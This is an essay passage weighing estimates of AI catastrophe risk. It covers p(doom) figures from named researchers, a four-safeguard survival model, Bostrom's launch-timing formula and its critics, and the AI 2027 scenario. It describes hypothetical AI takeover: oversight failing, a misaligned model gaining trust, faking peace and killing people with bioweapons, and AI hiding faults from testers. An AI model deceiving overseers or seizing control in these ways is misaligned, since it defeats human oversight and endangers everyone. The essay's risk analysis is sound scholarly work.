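Whether it makes sense to wait for a better AI depends on how dangerous the first one would be. People in the field often express that danger as a single number, their p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the alarm in September, when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Definitions of "doom" also vary, with some people counting only human extinction and others including the collapse of civilization.

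### What is p(doom) the probability of?

Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills every human within ten years at more than 10%, and Soares puts it at more than 50%. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to MyJoyOnline, so he is mostly worried about systems that nobody has built yet. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's book with Yudkowsky, predicts extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence but doesn't give a date. If Soares is 95% sure that a superintelligence would kill us, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years implies that he sees about a 53% chance of somebody building one by then. Someone who agreed with him about the danger but didn't expect superintelligence before 2050 would put the ten-year risk close to zero.

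When Hinton left Google in 2023, he put the chance of AI "taking over" at roughly 50%, according to the newsletter article *What Are the Odds?* (2026). About eighteen months later, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years at 10–20%. The two figures are compatible, though the newsletter presents them as a change of mind and may be right. For example, if there is a 50% chance that AI takes over and a 30% chance that a takeover is catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe from takeover is 15%.

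Christiano has answered several of these questions separately. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists his estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He also thought about half of takeovers would kill billions of people, so takeovers account for only about 11 of the 20 percentage points. The other nine presumably come from other causes, such as a war fought with weapons that AI invented. Nearly half of the 20% may therefore come from what people do with AI.

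Small changes in a question's wording can also affect the estimates. The widely reported 5% from the survey of 2,778 AI researchers covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Some of the researchers were asked only about cases where this happened because humans couldn't control AI. That is only one way it could happen, so their estimates should have been lower, but their median was 10%.

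| Who | When | What would happen | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evan Hubinger** | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | None | Over 10% |
| **Nate Soares** | November 2026 | AI wipes us out within ten years | None | Over 50% |
| **Yudkowsky and Soares** | 2025 | Everyone dies | Someone builds superintelligence with today's methods | Nearly certain |
| **Geoffrey Hinton** | 2023 | AI takes over | None | About 50% |
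| **Geoffrey Hinton** | About eighteen months later | AI causes a catastrophe within 30 years | None | 10–20% |
| **AI researchers (median)** | 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| **Forecasting Research Institute's experts (median)** | 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | AI advances rapidly by 2030 | 10% |

Two people can also give the same number for different reasons. If takeover is 20% likely and kills half of us on average, as Greenblatt expects, the expected share of humanity killed by a takeover is 10%. It's also about 10% if takeover is 11% likely and kills 89%, as Levin expects. But we are almost twice as likely to lose control of our future in the first case.

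People who give low estimates can still be concerned about AI. Ben Garfinkel put the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4%, but thought this risk justified major efforts to understand and reduce it.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, try to make these estimates easier to argue about by breaking them into parts. They reason that AI will destroy humanity only if it becomes extremely powerful and then turns that power against us. That leaves four main ways for us to survive:

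- **Technical plateau:** AI stops advancing because the science is too hard.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban AI that is powerful enough to destroy us.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up.

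Each slice has an obvious weakness. Companies are putting so much money and talent into AI that a technical plateau would be surprising, and AI may soon help improve itself. A ban would require nearly every country to give up something it wants. Powerful AIs could come into conflict with us over resources, or because we try to control them. Oversight would have to keep working against increasingly capable systems, and every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human inspector or an off switch.

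Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years rather than the next ten. They count humanity as lost if everyone dies, if the population falls drastically, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count it as lost if AI rules politically but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. McCoy's zoo could therefore count as survival if its keepers allowed people enough of that freedom.

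To estimate the risk, they take the chance that there is no technical plateau and multiply it by the chance that there is also no ban, given that there was no plateau. They continue in the same way through alignment and oversight. If each has a 50% chance of saving us once everything before it has failed, the chance that all four fail is

*0.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.06*

or about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, the risk is

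*0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66*

or about 66%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is one in ten thousand. The person who says 90% is nine times as confident in each story as the person who says 10%, but ends up with a risk 6,561 times smaller. This may explain part of the enormous spread in published estimates.

Benevolence comes in under alignment. An AI doesn't have to love us to keep us alive, and a tolerant one would do as long as it stayed tolerant for thousands of years. If we change only the chance that the AI's goals spare us, the total risk moves like this:

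| Chance that the AI's goals spare us | Risk if the other three each have a 50% chance | Risk if the other three each have a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 12.5% | 73% |
| **10%** | 11% | 66% |
| **50%** | 6% | 36% |
| **90%** | 1% | 7% |

Going from 10% to 90% confidence in the AI's goals divides the risk by nine in both columns. This lowers the estimate by only about 10 percentage points for someone with moderate faith in plateaus and oversight, compared with 58 for someone who has almost none. Someone who gives benevolence no chance could still put the total risk as low as 12.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares reach near-certainty by assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, which rules out both plateaus, and by having very little faith in oversight.

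Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk of AI destroying humanity is at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% sure that AI will never become powerful enough to do so. To get the total below 5%, you would also have to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. This takes a lot of confidence, as they say, but some people have it. The calculation can't prove those people wrong, but they can use it to see which estimates they have to defend.

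### What does the multiplication hide?

The method works only if each number takes account of the earlier failures, which is easy to forget. Suppose that a technical plateau is 50% likely, and that humanity is equally likely to turn out careful or reckless. In the careful world, a ban, alignment and oversight each have a 90% chance of working, and in the reckless world each has a 10% chance. Each is then 50% likely overall, and multiplying four 50% chances gives 6%. But the real risk is

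*0.5 × (0.5 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 0.18*

or about 18%. If there is no ban, we are probably in the reckless world, where alignment and oversight will probably fail too. The model has no separate slice for human folly, but folly can put holes in three of the slices at once.

Strengthening one safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety system stops it, so nobody is frightened enough to ban more powerful AI, and in 2040 a stronger one gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to use accidents as arguments for a ban. That might work, but only if people draw the right lesson, and the break-in at Hugging Face hasn't led to a ban.

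The long time frame makes some of the stories much harder to believe. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it will probably last our lifetimes but has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. When Rory Svarc defended the alignment story, Cappelen and colleagues replied that an alignment failure could happen at any point over thousands of years, and that people may not be able to deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. Their estimates are therefore hard to compare with Hubinger's, since a safeguard could hold for the next ten years but fail in the year 3000.

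The answer also depends on how we set up the problem. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the method as reversing the usual reasoning, because it assumes that powerful AI will destroy us and then looks for what might save us. We could instead list four things that all have to go right: the developers choose good goals, the training instils them, nobody steals or retrains the AI, and no war interrupts the work. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is 94% instead of 6%. People tend to give middling probabilities to steps they're unsure about, and multiplying several of these makes any outcome that requires all the steps look unlikely, whether it is survival or extinction.

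Even a correct average can give the wrong impression. Suppose each of the four safeguards has either a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, and we don't know which. The average risk is still about 6%, but there is a 69% chance that the true risk is below 1%. Most of the average comes from the few combinations in which nearly every safeguard is likely to fail. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages are misleading for this reason, and that the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3%. This is a good reason to find out which situation we are in before building anything. But if we had to decide today whether to launch a superintelligence, we should use the 6%, because we might be in one of the dangerous situations.

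### How much would waiting cost?

Cappelen and colleagues mostly leave out the other ways in which humanity could destroy itself. If these carry a combined risk of 0.2% a year and a good superintelligence would end them, a ten-year delay lowers our chance of survival by about 2 percentage points, as it did with a good AI ruler. For the wait to be worthwhile, research then has to reduce a 10% risk from AI to about 8%, but a 50% risk only to just below 49%. The more dangerous AI is, the less we lose by waiting, because we would have been less likely to survive the launch anyway.

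Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, gives a more general rule, summarized by Bostrom, that we should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the background risk. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. After one year it is 18%, so the chance of a safe launch has risen from 80% to 82%. That is growth of 2.5%, far more than the background risk of 0.2%, so we should wait. With these numbers, the best time to launch is in about 22 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to roughly 2%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even higher risks.

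The 0.2% may be too high if we only care about extinction. The superforecasters' 0.6% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than AI is less than 0.01% a year. A ten-year delay would then add less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk from those causes, and almost any progress in safety would justify it.

It may also be too low if waiting is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A delay that rival countries agree on is therefore safer than one in which each side suspects the other of secretly continuing to develop AI.

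### What if we count the people who will die anyway?

A background risk of 0.2% a year is small compared with an ordinary person's chance of dying. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence if it could prevent nearly all of these deaths. He thinks building it is more like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette, the common comparison.

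Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average. If medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If the AI could add only 20 years to our lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

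This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also works out the best time to launch if safety research lowers the risk while we wait. Let *p* be the risk if we launch today and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the present death rate, 1 in 40 a year, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The best waiting time is

*t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ]*

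or zero if this comes out negative. Binder's rule helps to explain the result. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the chance of a safe launch grows by 2.5% in the first year. But about 2.5% of people also die in that year, so there's hardly any reason to wait.

We can use the same formula to find the best delay if all we count is whether humanity survives, by replacing the present death rate with 0.2% and setting the later one to zero. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the two approaches give:

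| Risk from launching today | Best delay, counting only humanity's survival | Best delay, counting years of life for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 9 years | None |
| **20%** | 22 years | 8 months |
| **50%** | 31 years | 9 years |

In the version of the model that counts years of life, launching immediately is the best choice even at a 95% risk if safety research is making no progress. But this result depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that if each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before, the best choice in the same model at a 50% risk is never to launch.

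Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful once the AI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers will learn fastest from the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts a few months or years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the AI being unable to hide its faults from the people testing it, and on competitors allowing the testers enough time. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into military programs or turning into a permanent ban.

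He adds that people might accept even a 100% chance of misalignment, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. But survival alone wouldn't justify that choice. If a superintelligence simply left us alone, we'd still have only our 40 years. We'd get the other 1,360 only if it also chose to provide the medicine, or if people could make it do so.

Critics have mostly accepted the arithmetic and objected to what it leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks they wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the idea absurd.

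In the comments on Bostrom's paper, Kulveit argued that counting healthy years of life doesn't capture people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which favors an earlier launch. He admitted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had put off.

Habryka objected that if earlier generations had followed this method, each would have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The conclusion follows almost automatically if you assume that only people now alive count and that only AI can save them from ageing. Bostrom replied that he was defending this only as one of several ethical views that deserve some weight. In 2003 he had argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity safer, because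 of all the people who might live in the future.

Another commenter pointed out that the same argument applies to cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Cryonics probably won't work, but you have little to lose by trying it, and unlike superintelligence it doesn't endanger anyone else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. In the paper, he gives the example of a breakthrough expected to cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of us could still expect to be alive.

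The model also assumes that nothing worse than death can happen. A commenter worried that powerful people might align the AI with themselves and rule everyone else forever, which could be worse than dying. The 97% figure doesn't include this kind of risk, and people who think humans are the greater danger have particular reason to take it seriously.

Bostrom has shown that someone who cares mostly about people now alive can rationally accept a high risk, but it doesn't follow that a government or company should accept that risk for everyone. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. A sick 80-year-old and a healthy 20-year-old would choose different launch dates even if they agreed about every probability, and neither could launch a superintelligence that affected only them.

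### What can a story show?

Stories about the future have probably persuaded more people than any of these formulas. The best known is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research and stays a few months ahead of China. In 2027 its staff find evidence that their latest model is misaligned, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

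In one ending, the committee carries on. The model's successor wins the government's trust, makes a sham peace with China's AI and later kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down and outside researchers help. The company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, then builds a superintelligence that obeys instructions. People prosper, but a small committee holds most of the power.

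A story like this gives an answer to people who say they can't imagine how AI could kill us. It also commits its authors to particular steps, such as AI speeding up AI research, which other people can check as the dates pass. And it shows which decisions matter most if its authors are right. The two endings start from the same technology and people, and diverge over a single committee decision.

A hopeful story and a fearful one can't show how likely either ending is. Having two possible endings doesn't give each a 50% chance, and extra details make a story more convincing but less probable. If a story has 20 steps and each is 90% likely once the previous ones have happened, the story has only about a 12% chance. But its ending may still be likely, because other stories could end the same way. If fifty stories share an ending, each has a 1% chance, and no two could both happen, together they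 give that ending a 50% chance.

We can compare the scenarios by asking which of the four safeguards fails in each. In both endings of *AI 2027*, there is no plateau and no ban, and the company's first attempt at alignment fails. Oversight detects the problem both times, but in the fatal ending the people in charge ignore it. Even in the happy ending, the company makes the superintelligence obedient rather than relying on it to become kind by itself. Everyone else then depends on the goodwill of the committee it obeys, which is what LeCun worries about.

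People who expect superintelligence to be benevolent seldom match the detail of the fearful scenarios when they describe how it would come to care about us, or what it would do when its owners told it to stop. Gawdat's story of the general and his disobedient AI army is an exception, and its weak step is easy to find because he tells the story step by step.
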